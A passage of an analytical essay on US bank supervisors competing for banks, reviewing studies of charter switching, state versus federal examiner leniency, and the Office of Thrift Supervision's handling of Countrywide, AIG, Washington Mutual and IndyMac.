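| National to state | 12% | 5% | almost zero | 288 |
| State to national | 13% or 14%, depending on the sample | 4% | almost zero | 98 |

It grew because *u* and *v* were correlated. The hidden traits that led banks to switch went with worse ratings, so switchers were weaker than they looked on paper and received good ratings anyway. The "almost zero" estimate describes what would happen to a typical bank, but 6.3 percent of the ratings given to banks leaving national charters were poor because, on Rezende's reading, the banks that switched were worse than typical.

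### Do fees really move banks?

The method depends on banks caring about fees. *Why Do De Novo Banks Choose a National Charter?* (Whalen 2010), a working paper by an OCC economist, gives a separate view of this, using the 1,663 banks that opened between 1998 and 2008. A new bank has no rating to escape, so its choice reflects a charter's other advantages. On average, 25.5 percent of each year's new banks took national charters from 1998 to 2003, and 12.9 percent did from 2004 to 2008. About 10 percent of the national banks that opened in the first period had switched to a state charter by mid-2008, while 1 percent of the new state banks had switched to a national one.

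Whalen estimated that a small national bank paid about 50 percent more for supervision than a state bank of the same size. He also found that new national banks avoided highly competitive markets, as firms with higher costs would. Markets that cross state lines did not attract noticeably more national banks than others, so he found no sign that small new banks valued their freedom from state law. New national banks were more common where mergers had recently absorbed older ones, perhaps because the mergers left experienced managers who already knew the OCC looking for work. An earlier study of established national banks, Whalen (2002), had found only a weak link between a bank's operating costs and its decision to switch to a state charter.

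Whalen's own figures raise doubts about how much of the shift fees can explain. A national bank with $50 million in assets paid an extra $15,171 a year in fees. Young national banks of about that size spent $499,000 a year more on running costs than comparable state banks, so fees made up only 3 percent of the difference. The OCC charged the same fees everywhere, but half of the new banks in Texas chose national charters, compared with only 1.6 percent in North Carolina. Whalen could not measure the fee gap for every state and year, so he used stand-ins, such as the share of a state's banking assets held by state banks. Lenient examiners would raise that share as readily as low fees would. He suggested that later work might use data on enforcement actions to compare how heavy supervision is under each charter.

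Rezende's analysis requires only that fees lead some banks to switch, and the evidence for this is fairly good, at least for banks leaving the OCC.

### What could still be wrong with the rating results

Rezende had the OCC's fee schedule for every year, but he collected the states' schedules in early 2013 and applied them to all twenty years. He says some state schedules must have changed over that time. If the errors are random, they mainly make fees a weaker predictor of which banks switched. It would be worse if states had changed their fees because banks were leaving, as the OCC did in the 1990s, since the fees would then be partly a result of the switching they are supposed to explain.

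National banks help avoid this problem because their decisions to leave depended mainly on the OCC's fees. Using only those fees, Rezende also found a fall of about 12 percentage points.

The estimates for state banks fail the same check. The OCC's fees did not predict which of them would switch, so they should have been useless as an instrument. Yet the model that relied on fees alone produced a fall of about 14 points, the same as every other version. Something other than fees must have produced that number, most likely the assumption that *u* and *v* follow bell curves. Rezende acknowledges that this assumption can yield an answer without an instrument, and he attributes most of the difference between his two sets of estimates to the form of the model. But he also points out that the estimates became more precise when he added better information about fees. In one version for state banks,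 however, the correlation between *u* and *v* came out at exactly 1, the highest possible value, which is usually a sign that the data cannot support the model.

Only 98 examinations involved banks that had just moved from a state to a national charter, and only three of those (3.1 percent) resulted in poor ratings. The state fees needed for the analysis were available for only 59 of the 98. The result for banks leaving national charters deserves much more weight because it rests on 288 examinations and an instrument that works, although the estimated effect ranges from about 5 to about 12 points depending on the method.

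This weakness also affects the explanation for the better ratings. State and federal examiners who alternate at the same bank do not always give it the same rating, so a bank might improve its rating just by moving to the more lenient one. But if state examiners were simply more lenient, banks that left them for the OCC should have received worse ratings. Rezende found that ratings improved after switches in both directions, which suggests that supervisors treat newcomers gently or that each bank finds the supervisor who suits it. If the state-to-national result is unreliable, more lenient state examiners could explain most of the remaining improvement.

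Rezende says his results are consistent with agencies competing for banks, but that more research is needed to show that competition is the cause. He also points out that his method cannot detect whether agencies go easy on the banks they already have for fear of losing them. If they do, the ratings of banks that stayed would also be too generous, and comparing them with switchers would understate how much competition inflates ratings.

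Nearly all the switches in his data happened before the agencies and Congress tightened the conversion rules in 2009 and 2010, and all of them involved small banks. Colonial, with $25 billion in assets, was 50 times larger than the largest bank in the sample. Fees do little to explain why a bank of that size switches, so he left such banks out.

### Do banks that switch fail more often?

A rating is a supervisor's opinion, which can be checked against later bank failures. If a new supervisor gives a 2 to banks that the old one would have rated 3, banks rated 2 after switching should fail more often than other banks rated 2.

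Rezende first followed banks that were open at the end of 2006 through the financial crisis to 2012. Among banks rated 1, those that had switched charters between 2003 and 2006 failed about three times as often as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers failed about one and a half times as often.

He then used a statistical model covering 10,352 banks of all sizes, of which 289 failed or needed help from the FDIC between 1998 and 2012. A bank that had not switched recently had a 0.27 percent chance of failing in a given year, compared with 0.74 percent for a bank with the same ratings and similar accounts that had switched in the past four years.

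Before Rezende controlled for ratings, banks that switched were 2.2 times as likely to fail as banks that didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. After he controlled for ratings, switchers were 2.7 times as likely to fail, and the difference was significant. He reads the increase as a sign that switchers' ratings were too good. This seems a weak argument, since the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the margin of error on either. The finding that switchers failed more often than other banks with the same ratings is stronger, but he did not use fees in this part of the work, so it cannot show that switching made any bank riskier. Banks with problems that examiners have not yet found may have more reason to switch.

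### Rosen's case for switching

Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, viewed switching much more favorably. (Rezende, Whalen and Rosen all worked for agencies that supervise banks, so their employers had a stake in the question.) In a 2003 article, he had asked whether competition among supervisors was useful or destructive, and suggested that some examiners want a "quiet life" and dislike banks that are complicated to examine. A bank with a sound new idea might then have to leave its supervisor to try it, or an examiner might be glad to see it go.

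Rosen's 2005 study tested whether banks that switched supervisors became more profitable and whether they failed more often. He counted any change of supervisor among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC as a switch, even when a state bank kept its charter. The main results held when he counted only changes of charter. He excluded the third of switches that followed mergers, since two merging banks with different supervisors have to drop one of them. If competition among supervisors was useful, he expected switchers to earn more without failing more often. If supervisors were competing by being lax, he expected more failures, with no extra profit to make up for them.

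Switching made little difference to profits before 1992 but a considerable difference from then on. From the year before a switch to five years after it, a bank's annual return rose by 0.21 percentage points of its assets relative to banks that never switched, which is about a fifth of the average return. Lower fees cannot explain most of that gain, because the national banks in Rezende's sample paid the OCC only about $56,000 a year. They averaged $155 million in assets, so a gain of 0.21 points is about $330,000 a year. Most of the gain must have come from what the banks did differently. They may have found better business that their old examiners had discouraged, or they may have taken more risk.

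Rosen's measures of risk gave mixed results. The accounting measure he considered best, returns relative to how much they varied from year to year, rose, which suggested less risk. But banks that switched after 1991 let their equity, the cushion that absorbs losses, fall by 0.63 percentage points as a share of assets. Their losses on bad loans rose relative to other banks', though Rosen attributed this to a large fall in losses at the banks that stayed.

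Rosen's results on failure depend on the comparison. Banks that switched after 1991 had about twice the odds of failing within five years as banks with similar accounts at the same date. Rosen argued that this test was too harsh because the switchers' profits had risen, so it matched them with stronger banks. He preferred to predict each bank's chance of failure from its condition in the year it switched. Using that method, he predicted that 0.30 percent of these banks would fail within five years, and 0.17 percent did. He concluded that switching had not made banks more likely to fail.

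That conclusion rests on very few failures. Banks made only 1,028 switches of any kind between 1992 and 2001, so a failure rate of 0.17 percent means at most two banks failed. Rosen's objection to the harsher test also applies to Rezende's model, because it too compared banks with similar current profits, but not to Rezende's simpler count of failures after 2006, which matched banks only by rating.

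Rosen and Rezende also studied different periods. Rosen's data on failures end in 2004, after a decade in which hardly any banks failed, while Rezende's run through the financial crisis. A bank that switched supervisors to lend faster to property developers could therefore look like a success in Rosen's data and appear among the failures in Rezende's.

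## Do state and federal supervisors judge the same bank differently?

Rezende's results could mean that state examiners are more lenient than federal ones. Comparing state banks with national banks would not settle this, because the banks chose their charters. A fair test needs state and federal examiners to rate the same bank, without the bank choosing who examines it. Congress created these conditions in 1994 as a side effect of trying to reduce paperwork.

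### Taking turns

A 1991 law set the limits of 12 and 18 months between full examinations, which could leave a state bank facing two examinations in the same year, one by its state and one by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. In the Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994, Congress told the FFIEC to specify when a federal agency could accept a state's examination in place of its own. The FFIEC did so in 1995, and by 1996 state and federal examiners were taking turns in most of the country.

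Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination alternate between federal and state examiners. Federal Reserve members must also have less than $10 billion in assets. The FDIC alternates with the states only at banks with less than $250 million, and examines larger ones jointly with the state under one lead agency. Each federal agency decides whether a state's examiners are good enough, based on their reports, their department's budget and its accreditation.

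Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare supervisors. Ideally, a state team and a federal team would examine the same bank on the same day without talking to each other. The rotation comes close because the turns follow the calendar, regardless of the bank's condition. A bank's health may change from year to year, but over thousands of banks there is no reason for the bad years to coincide with federal visits.

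The 2013 revision, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2013), covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Most of the banks were small. In 1996 those supervised by the FDIC averaged $95 million in assets, and the Federal Reserve members $160 million. The economists treated each rating as a sum:

rating = (the bank's usual level) + (the level for all banks in that quarter) + *β* if federal examiners led + chance

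Accounting for each bank's usual level removes lasting differences between banks, and accounting for the quarterly level removes the effect of a nationwide recession. *β* is then the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank.

### How large is the gap?

Federal examiners rated a bank about a tenth of a grade more harshly than state examiners did (*β* = 0.095, standard error 0.011). Since examiners give whole-number grades, this is like rating one bank in ten a full grade worse. The gap was widest for the management component (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057). The gap was almost the same for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, so a state bank would gain little, on average, by changing its federal supervisor while keeping its state charter.

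The difference is easier to see in the count of rating changes:

| Change in the bank's composite rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of Federal Reserve members | 476 | 179 |
| Downgrades of other state banks | 3,189 | 2,102 |
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 | 844 |
| All upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 |

According to the published abstract, federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners. On these counts, the ratio is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners also made more upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one.

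Banks also reported slightly more bad loans, slightly more capital and slightly lower profits after a federal examination than after a state one. For a bank with $95 million in assets, the differences were about $45,000 more capital and $16,000 a year less profit. Bad loans rose by 0.04 percentage points from an average of 1.16 percent of all loans. Federal examiners probably made banks admit to losses they had put off recognizing, since an examination is unlikely to make borrowers stop paying. Lending grew at the same pace under both, so there was no sign that the stricter examiners were restricting credit.

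Some banks also began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. If they did so to look better to the stricter examiners, the real gap between federal and state standards is wider than the gap in ratings.

### Did leniency lead to failures?

Because stricter examiners are not necessarily better, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether banks did worse where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. In states where the rate of bank failure was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 percent wider. The gap was also wider where banks had repaid less of their 2008 federal bailout money and where the FDIC had sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts.

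The link was strongest for "problem banks", which are rated 4 or 5. States with more of them had a wider gap, and once the economists controlled for this, the failure rate explained nothing further. A bank whose federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with its state ratings was about 40 percent more likely to become a problem bank later. This held after they controlled for the bank's average past rating and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction.

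But the examiners themselves decide which banks get a 4 or a 5, so if federal examiners are harsher on a bank, they are more likely to label it a problem even when it is no weaker than its neighbors. Using actual failures instead would avoid this circularity, but there were too few for the bank-level test. The state-level link with failures could also arise because a collapse in local property prices both causes failures and makes state examiners more forgiving. The results are consistent with lenient examiners delaying necessary corrections, but the economists acknowledged that they could not show cause and effect.

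The study also covers the start of the rotation. Before then, both supervisors examined state banks in every cycle, and afterwards the federal examiners came only every other time. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 of a grade after the change, and the bad loans they reported fell by 0.15 percentage points. This suggests that alternating examiners made supervision more lenient, provided that the stricter supervisor's view had prevailed when both were present.

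### Why would state examiners be more lenient?

The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by about half. Falling house prices widened it by about a fifth. A bad rating can push a bank toward closure or a sale to an out-of-state buyer, and the state then loses jobs and loans. The national insurance fund bears the cost of delay, as Butler and Macey had argued. If the economists are right, state examiners are most lenient when banks most need correcting.

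Staff quality mattered less. The gap was somewhat narrower in states that spent more of their budgets on training and had more examiners with over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made no difference.

The economists found no sign that the revolving door between regulators and finance leads examiners to go easy on banks that might later hire them. Using résumés posted online, they estimated how many of each state's examiners went on to jobs in finance. States where more examiners did so had stricter ones, perhaps because banks hire the most capable. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. PBS reported that three of the economists doubted that the revolving door was to blame for weak regulation. They studied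 regulators' careers further in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi 2014).

For charter shopping, the important question is whether state agencies go easy on banks to protect their fee income. The economists had no data on the fees banks paid, so they used size as a stand-in, since larger banks pay more. The gap was about a third wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average. Fees could explain this, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to examine. In the first draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) treated a similar result as suggestive evidence that banks had captured their state supervisors. The 2014 abstract reports "no support for regulator self-interest". That seems too strong for fees, since the test can't separate their effect from those of employment and difficulty of examination.

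### The state supervisors' reply

The 2012 draft angered the state supervisors it described, and in March of that year their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), wrote to the economists. CSBS (2012) complained that they had not consulted any state regulator and that their main example of inconsistent supervision, Washington Mutual, had nothing to do with the states. Washington Mutual was a federal thrift supervised by the OTS, with the FDIC in a backup role.

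Most of the letter was about how examinations work. State and federal supervisors share their findings whichever agency leads the examination, and examiners from both often attend, especially when they expect a downgrade. In a joint examination, the lead agency manages the work but both agencies settle the rating. If they cannot agree, each may issue its own, but this is rare. CSBS also rejected the draft's statement that ratings do not change between examinations. During the crisis, supervisors who were too busy to visit had often downgraded banks based on their quarterly reports. CSBS dismissed the suggestion that federal examiners might downgrade a bank early because they expected the state to be lenient.

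CSBS could not check the calculations without the ratings data, but it denied that alternating examinations could serve as an experiment. It argued that a bank's condition can change a great deal in a year or more, and that a weakness one team notices may not cause losses until the next team arrives. A downgrade therefore does not show that the previous rating was wrong, and a harsher rating is not necessarily better. CSBS also said that federal examiners bring a national view, while state examiners know local conditions and can sometimes rescue a weak bank without the FDIC having to pay. It called the tension between them productive and said the draft was wrong to describe it as competition.

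It also pointed out that 86 percent of the observations in one of the draft's tables came from banks supervised by the FDIC, and that the FDIC had made more of both the upgrades and the downgrades. It called the charge of capture unsupported and insulting.

Finally, CSBS argued that the economists were looking at the wrong banks. It said that small banks had not brought down the financial system and that the insurance fund had handled their failures as intended. The government had rescued the largest banks, yet their supervisors had never taken formal enforcement action against them or classed them as problems. In November 2008, Bair asked how Citigroup's liquidity could be rated 3 when the OCC was close to shutting the company's national banks. The Comptroller replied that the rating anticipated the rescue the FDIC's board was about to approve. CSBS also worried that people with a political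 agenda would misuse the study.

### Which objections did the economists answer?

Seru and his three coauthors dropped the charge of capture from later versions of their paper. Seru had already told Rehm, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that he had no conclusive evidence of states protecting their budgets. In the 2013 revision, the four also thanked CSBS for its feedback and stated that ratings "rarely" change between examinations. That only partly answers CSBS, because the downgrades it described came during the crisis, when unemployment was high and the measured gap was widest.

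The point about upgrades disappeared in the revision. The FDIC's share of upgrades at the banks it supervised fell from 58 percent in the draft to 46 percent a year later, and the economists did not explain the change. They first wrote that states did not systematically overturn federal decisions, then that states partly counteracted them. The downgrade result deserves more trust because it changed much less, with the FDIC's share going from 65 to 60 percent and the Federal Reserve's from 76 to 73 percent.

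The objection that banks change between visits, which California's banking commissioner also raised, is weak. Seru replied that over 15 years such changes should not all point one way. CSBS made a better point about consultation between agencies. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, agreed, telling Rehm that the difference between state and federal examinations comes down to who signs the report and talks to the banker. But consultation should bring the two sets of ratings closer together, so it makes a persistent gap harder to explain. The economists also got the same results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which state and federal examiners visit together.

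They did not answer the complaint about Washington Mutual, and the 2013 revision still opens with that bank. They also could not assess the largest banks, because those banks do not alternate between supervisors. Two of the original authors worked for Federal Reserve banks and the ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. Seru said the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper.

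### What the rotation cannot show

The rotation is convincing because banks could not choose their examiners, but for the same reason the study did not observe any charter shopping. It measured a difference in leniency that a bank could exploit by choosing a state charter. Federal examiners would still conduct every other exam, which limits the bank's potential gain and might make alternation a useful safeguard for compute operators.

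If state and federal examiners each did about half of the 45,102 examinations, federal examiners downgraded banks to 3 or worse in roughly 8 percent of their examinations, and state examiners did so in about 4 percent. Using the simpler method, Rezende found that leaving the OCC cut a national bank's chance of a poor rating by about 5 percentage points. State leniency might therefore explain much of that drop, even if state supervisors gave newcomers no special treatment.

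This assumes that the OCC is as strict as the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which the rotation cannot test because states never alternate exams with the OCC. Agarwal and colleagues also studied a wider sample of 11,628 banks and thrifts that included national banks. Across banks, OCC ratings were 0.13 of a grade harsher than state ratings. When they compared each bank only with itself, the OCC estimate relied on banks that changed charters, and the difference was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.14. That estimate is so imprecise that the OCC could be much stricter than the states, or more lenient.

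They also found that states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones attracted more new state banks, including some that relocated. That fits with banks seeking out lenient supervisors, but fast-growing states also attract new banks, and the economists controlled only for how many banks a state already had.

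## What did the Office of Thrift Supervision do to win and keep firms before 2008?

The rating studies provide little evidence about the largest firms and cannot show what officials were thinking. The record of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, helps with both. In 2007 the agency took over supervision of Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, from the OCC. Two of its thrifts failed in 2008, IndyMac Bank in July and Washington Mutual in September. Investigators for the Senate and the Treasury then published many of the agency's examination records and internal emails.

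### An agency that depended on mortgage lenders

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, explains that a thrift's charter requires it to hold most of its assets in mortgage lending. The OCC supervised many kinds of banks, but the OTS could grow only by attracting firms that wanted to make home loans or to own a firm that did.

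Washington Mutual (WaMu), with about $300 billion in assets, was the largest firm the OTS supervised. From 2005 to 2008 its fees equaled 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* puts the payments at $30 million a year or more, which implies a budget of at least $200 million. If WaMu had left, the OTS would have had to cut costs or raise other firms' fees by 14 to 18 percent.

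In 2008 the agency lost much more than WaMu. *Neglect and Inaction* (2009), a brief by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, counted five thrifts with $354 billion in assets that collapsed that year. Another seven, with $350 billion, found buyers or became entangled in their parent companies' bankruptcies. The agency stood to lose a large part of its income as a result.

The OTS presented light supervision as a service to the firms that paid for it. ProPublica, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, reported that the agency called these firms "customers" and wanted them to "operate with a wide breadth of freedom from regulatory intrusion". A 2003 photograph shows the agency's director, James Gilleran, holding a chainsaw beside representatives of three bankers' trade associations. It also shows John Reich, then vice chairman of the FDIC, who became head of the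 OTS in 2005.

The OTS resisted stricter mortgage standards. In late 2005 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wanted all the federal supervisors to tell lenders to check that a borrower could still afford an adjustable-rate loan after its low introductory rate ended. OTS director John Reich objected that thrifts knew how to manage such loans "through all kinds of economic cycles". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OTS argued for weaker restrictions using Washington Mutual's own figures on the business it would lose.

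The agencies issued the guidance in September 2006, after a congressional committee began asking questions. Other supervisors wanted prompt compliance, but the OTS gave thrifts more than a year. WaMu had calculated that the new standards would cut its lending by a third, and it decided to wait. The OTS's delay made a thrift charter more valuable than a national bank charter to a risky mortgage lender during that year. The advantage may have been smaller in practice, since the Center for Responsible Lending doubted that any of the agencies enforced the guidance firmly.

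### Countrywide's change of supervisor

Countrywide Financial Corporation owned a national bank, which the OCC supervised, while the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. On December 6, 2006, about ten weeks after the new mortgage guidance, Countrywide applied to the OTS to turn the bank into a federal thrift. The OTS approved the application on March 5, 2007 (Office of Thrift Supervision, *OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007), and the thrift opened a week later.

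The OTS supervised thrifts and their parent companies, so Countrywide left both of its old supervisors in a single step. A nationally chartered trust company that it owned merged into a subsidiary of the new thrift. The bank kept its offices and main lines of business.

The OTS had loose eligibility rules for such moves. With the agency's approval, any institution with shareholders could convert if it was eligible to join a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of the regional banks that lend to mortgage lenders. A Schwab bank used the same rule in 2007 (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2007). The OCC and the Federal Reserve commented on Countrywide's application, and the OTS attached numerous conditions.

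Countrywide said it wanted a single main regulator, a view it reached after "several months of strategic analysis", according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the thrift charter "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OKd*. He added that it suited a business built on real estate finance. The OTS also emphasized unified oversight of the bank and its parent.

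A former Countrywide executive gave the Washington Post a different reason, which ProPublica repeated: the OTS would be "more lenient". For example, the OCC and the Federal Reserve kept large banks' loan officers from helping to choose house appraisers, because a loan officer who wants a loan to go through has a reason to pick someone generous. The executive said the OTS "sold themselves on having a more liberal interpretation" of that restriction.

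This is the most direct testimony that an American supervisor offered leniency to win a firm, but it comes secondhand from an unnamed person, after the company's reputation had collapsed. The official explanation is also plausible, because a company that mostly makes home loans is a natural fit for a thrift charter. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can want one supervisor instead of two and also want that supervisor to be lenient.

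Countrywide had made many of its worst loans while the OCC supervised its bank, and the market for risky mortgages collapsed in July 2007, four months after its thrift opened. The OTS therefore did not cause most of its losses. Countrywide nearly failed that year, and the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* describes Bank of America's application to buy it. In February 2009, about two years after moving to the OTS, Countrywide applied to give up its thrift charter, which the OCC recorded as a step toward merging it into Bank of America's national bank.

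### How AIG came under a thrift supervisor

A company could also come under the OTS without converting a bank. AIG, an insurance group, bought a small savings and loan in the late 1990s, which made the OTS the supervisor of the group's parent holding company. State regulators still supervised AIG's insurance companies. The parent's other businesses included Financial Products, a division that sold credit default swaps.

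A credit default swap works much like insurance on a security. AIG collected regular payments and promised to cover the losses if the security failed. Many of its contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the security's market price fell or a rating agency downgraded AIG. AIG could therefore run out of cash while the securities were still paying.

The OTS missed this danger. Scott Polakoff, then the agency's acting director, told a Senate committee that his office had not fully assessed how exposed the swaps were to falling prices or a downgrade, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*, which quotes the news service CQ. AIG stopped selling the riskiest contracts in 2005, but by then it had enough of them to endanger the group. "We in 2004 should have taken an entirely different approach," Polakoff said. He also said nobody had foreseen how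 much cash AIG would need after its downgrade in September 2008.

ProPublica listed AIG among the companies that in effect shopped for the OTS, along with General Motors, General Electric and parts of Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Morgan Stanley. It gave no evidence of AIG's reasons, and a large company might buy a thrift just to take deposits and make loans. The OTS's mistake over AIG's swaps looks more like a lack of expertise than a favor. The agency was set up to supervise home lenders, but it had become responsible for a global seller of derivatives because AIG owned one small thrift.

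Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, drew a broader lesson for Congress. He said that letting companies pick a regulator allows them to look for the one who is more lenient or demands less capital. (He was arguing against a proposed federal charter for insurers, which would have taken companies away from state offices like his.)

### Washington Mutual and the FDIC

The Regulatory Review counts more than 500 deficiencies that examiners found at Washington Mutual, but no formal enforcement action followed. The OTS kept the bank's CAMELS rating at 2 from 2003 until February 2008, seven months before the bank failed.

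The emails show that the OTS was reluctant to press WaMu, its largest firm. When one OTS official called loans that required no information about income or assets "unsafe and unsound", the regional official in charge of WaMu's examiners dismissed him as a "lone ranger". In 2006 a WaMu employee reported that a colleague had got the OTS to "see the light" and soften a finding about underwriting, according to an exhibit in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' record of its April hearing. Senator Carl Levin said in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* that OTS director John Reich called WaMu his "biggest constituent" while preparing to meet its chief executive. The subcommittee reported that WaMu's chief risk officer had told it the OTS was "light-handed" compared with two other supervisors.

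None of these emails mentions fees, and one suggests a different motive. An OTS official wrote in September 2005 that it was "hard for us to justify doing much more than constantly nagging", because WaMu had not yet suffered serious losses. Examiners at an agency with a fixed budget might have felt the same about a profitable bank.

According to a July 2008 email, the OTS "almost always" drew up a memorandum of understanding, a written but unenforceable agreement, for thrifts rated 3. WaMu had been rated 3 since February, but the OTS did not issue its memorandum until September 7. It had settled for a resolution by WaMu's board that dealt only with short-term cash needs. For six months, then, the agency treated its largest firm more gently than it usually treated thrifts with the same rating. The size of WaMu's fees could explain this, and so could fear of frightening its depositors.

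The OTS also restricted the FDIC's access to WaMu. The FDIC insured WaMu's deposits and would have borne much of the cost of a failure. But under a 2002 agreement among the agencies, it could get access to a bank it did not supervise only by showing that the bank was already in poor condition or getting worse. The bank's own supervisor, which for WaMu was the OTS, judged whether the FDIC had shown this. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) called this logic "circular", since the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

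The FDIC asked to send in extra examiners every year from 2005 to 2008:

| Year | How the OTS responded |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Agreed, but kept the FDIC out of WaMu's subprime affiliate because it belonged to the parent company |
| 2006 | Refused, then two months later let the FDIC's one dedicated examiner work on site |
| 2007 | Agreed, but would not let the FDIC read the files on home loans |
| 2008 | Agreed, but objected that nine examiners was a lot |

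Internal emails from 2006 show that the OTS expected FDIC examiners would rarely join its examinations while a large thrift had a rating of 1 or 2. By giving WaMu a 2, the OTS helped keep out the agency most likely to question that rating. However, the agreement between the agencies told the FDIC to rely on the main supervisor's work as far as possible, and the FDIC conceded in 2006 that it did not disagree with the OTS's findings at the time.

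WaMu's rating also set the price of its deposit insurance. By the 2000s premiums varied with risk, as Butler and Macey had wanted, but the FDIC had to measure that risk mainly by capital and by the CAMELS rating from the bank's own supervisor. It kept a separate grade for its own use, from A (low concern) to E (serious concern), which did not affect the premium:

| Period | FDIC's own grade | OTS rating | Premium charged | Premium paid |
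|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 | None | None |
| July 2004 to July 2006 | B/C | 2 | None | None |
| March 2007 | B/C | 2 | $33.4 million | None |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 | $91.3 million | None |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | $39.2 million | $9.1 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | $51.7 million | $42.2 million |

The OTS was only partly responsible for WaMu's low deposit insurance premiums. Until 2007 the law barred the FDIC from charging any bank in the safest category while the fund was large enough, and Congress then gave banks that had paid into the fund earlier a credit, which covered WaMu's premiums for a year. But a rating of 4 in 2008 would have raised WaMu's rate from 10 cents to 28 cents per $100 of deposits. Risk-based premiums do little to discourage laxity if a lenient supervisor's rating determines them.

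In May 2008 the FDIC began arguing that WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital and should be downgraded from 3 to 4, which under OTS policy would normally have led to formal enforcement. The OTS wanted to keep the rating at 3. When the FDIC took the matter to OTS headquarters in September, the OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices had not finished their discussions. The agencies agreed on a 4 on September 18, a week before the bank failed.

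The FDIC had the power to act alone, but it would first have had to give the OTS a written recommendation and 60 days to act, and then ask its own board for approval. The OTS director sat on that board. A senior FDIC official told Senate staff that the other agencies would have seen independent action as an "act of war".

William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, thought the OTS and the FDIC simply had different jobs. A supervisor wants to help a troubled bank recover, while an insurer wants to resolve it before it loses more value. This difference could explain their dispute even if fees played no part, although an agency funded by fees has another reason to want the bank to survive.

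The FDIC's conduct is the best evidence that fees alone don't explain the OTS's favorable rating of WaMu. The FDIC collected no supervisory fees from WaMu and stood to lose a great deal if the bank failed, yet until 2008 it agreed that a rating of 2 was right. Its examiners reasoned that the risky loans were still performing and that nobody could have predicted how far house prices would fall. A system that lowers ratings only after losses appear would have rated WaMu too favorably under any supervisor. Fees may still help to explain why the OTS did so little about the faults it found, and why it resisted a second opinion.

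Reich testified that a run on the bank caused WaMu's failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw about $9 billion after IndyMac failed and another $17 billion in September. But WaMu had already lost more than $5 billion since late 2007, which gave depositors good reason to worry.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

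An OTS official helped IndyMac, a thrift in Pasadena, California, hide a weakness in its capital. In May 2008 its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections to its accounts for the quarter that ended March 31. The corrections would have pushed IndyMac's capital below 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the threshold for a "well-capitalized" bank. Below that threshold, a bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers and place with banks.

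On May 9 IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director, on a call with the auditor, whether money the parent company was putting in that day could count toward the March accounts. The director agreed. The parent contributed $50 million, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). IndyMac stayed "well-capitalized" on paper and did not have to ask the FDIC for anything. Six weeks later the OTS gave IndyMac a rating of 5. IndyMac failed on July 11, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

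An OTS spokesman, William Ruberry, said the matter came down to "a piece of paper in a file", according to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*. He meant that the money could properly have counted if, before the quarter ended, the parent had signed a binding promise to pay it. The inspector general found that the parent had about $18.3 million in cash on March 31, but the parent had made no such promise, and its board had intended the money for the next quarter. The auditors had never seen such a case and told the inspector general they accepted it only because the OTS had approved it.

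The official was Darrel Dochow, whose region also supervised WaMu and Downey Savings, another large thrift that failed that year. National Mortgage News' *OTS Suspends Veteran Regulator in IndyMac Matter* reported his removal. The OTS found five other thrifts that had backdated capital since the start of 2007, and only one was in his region. That makes it harder to blame the backdating on one bad regional director rather than on the agency's dependence on fees.

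The agency's responses to the five cases varied:

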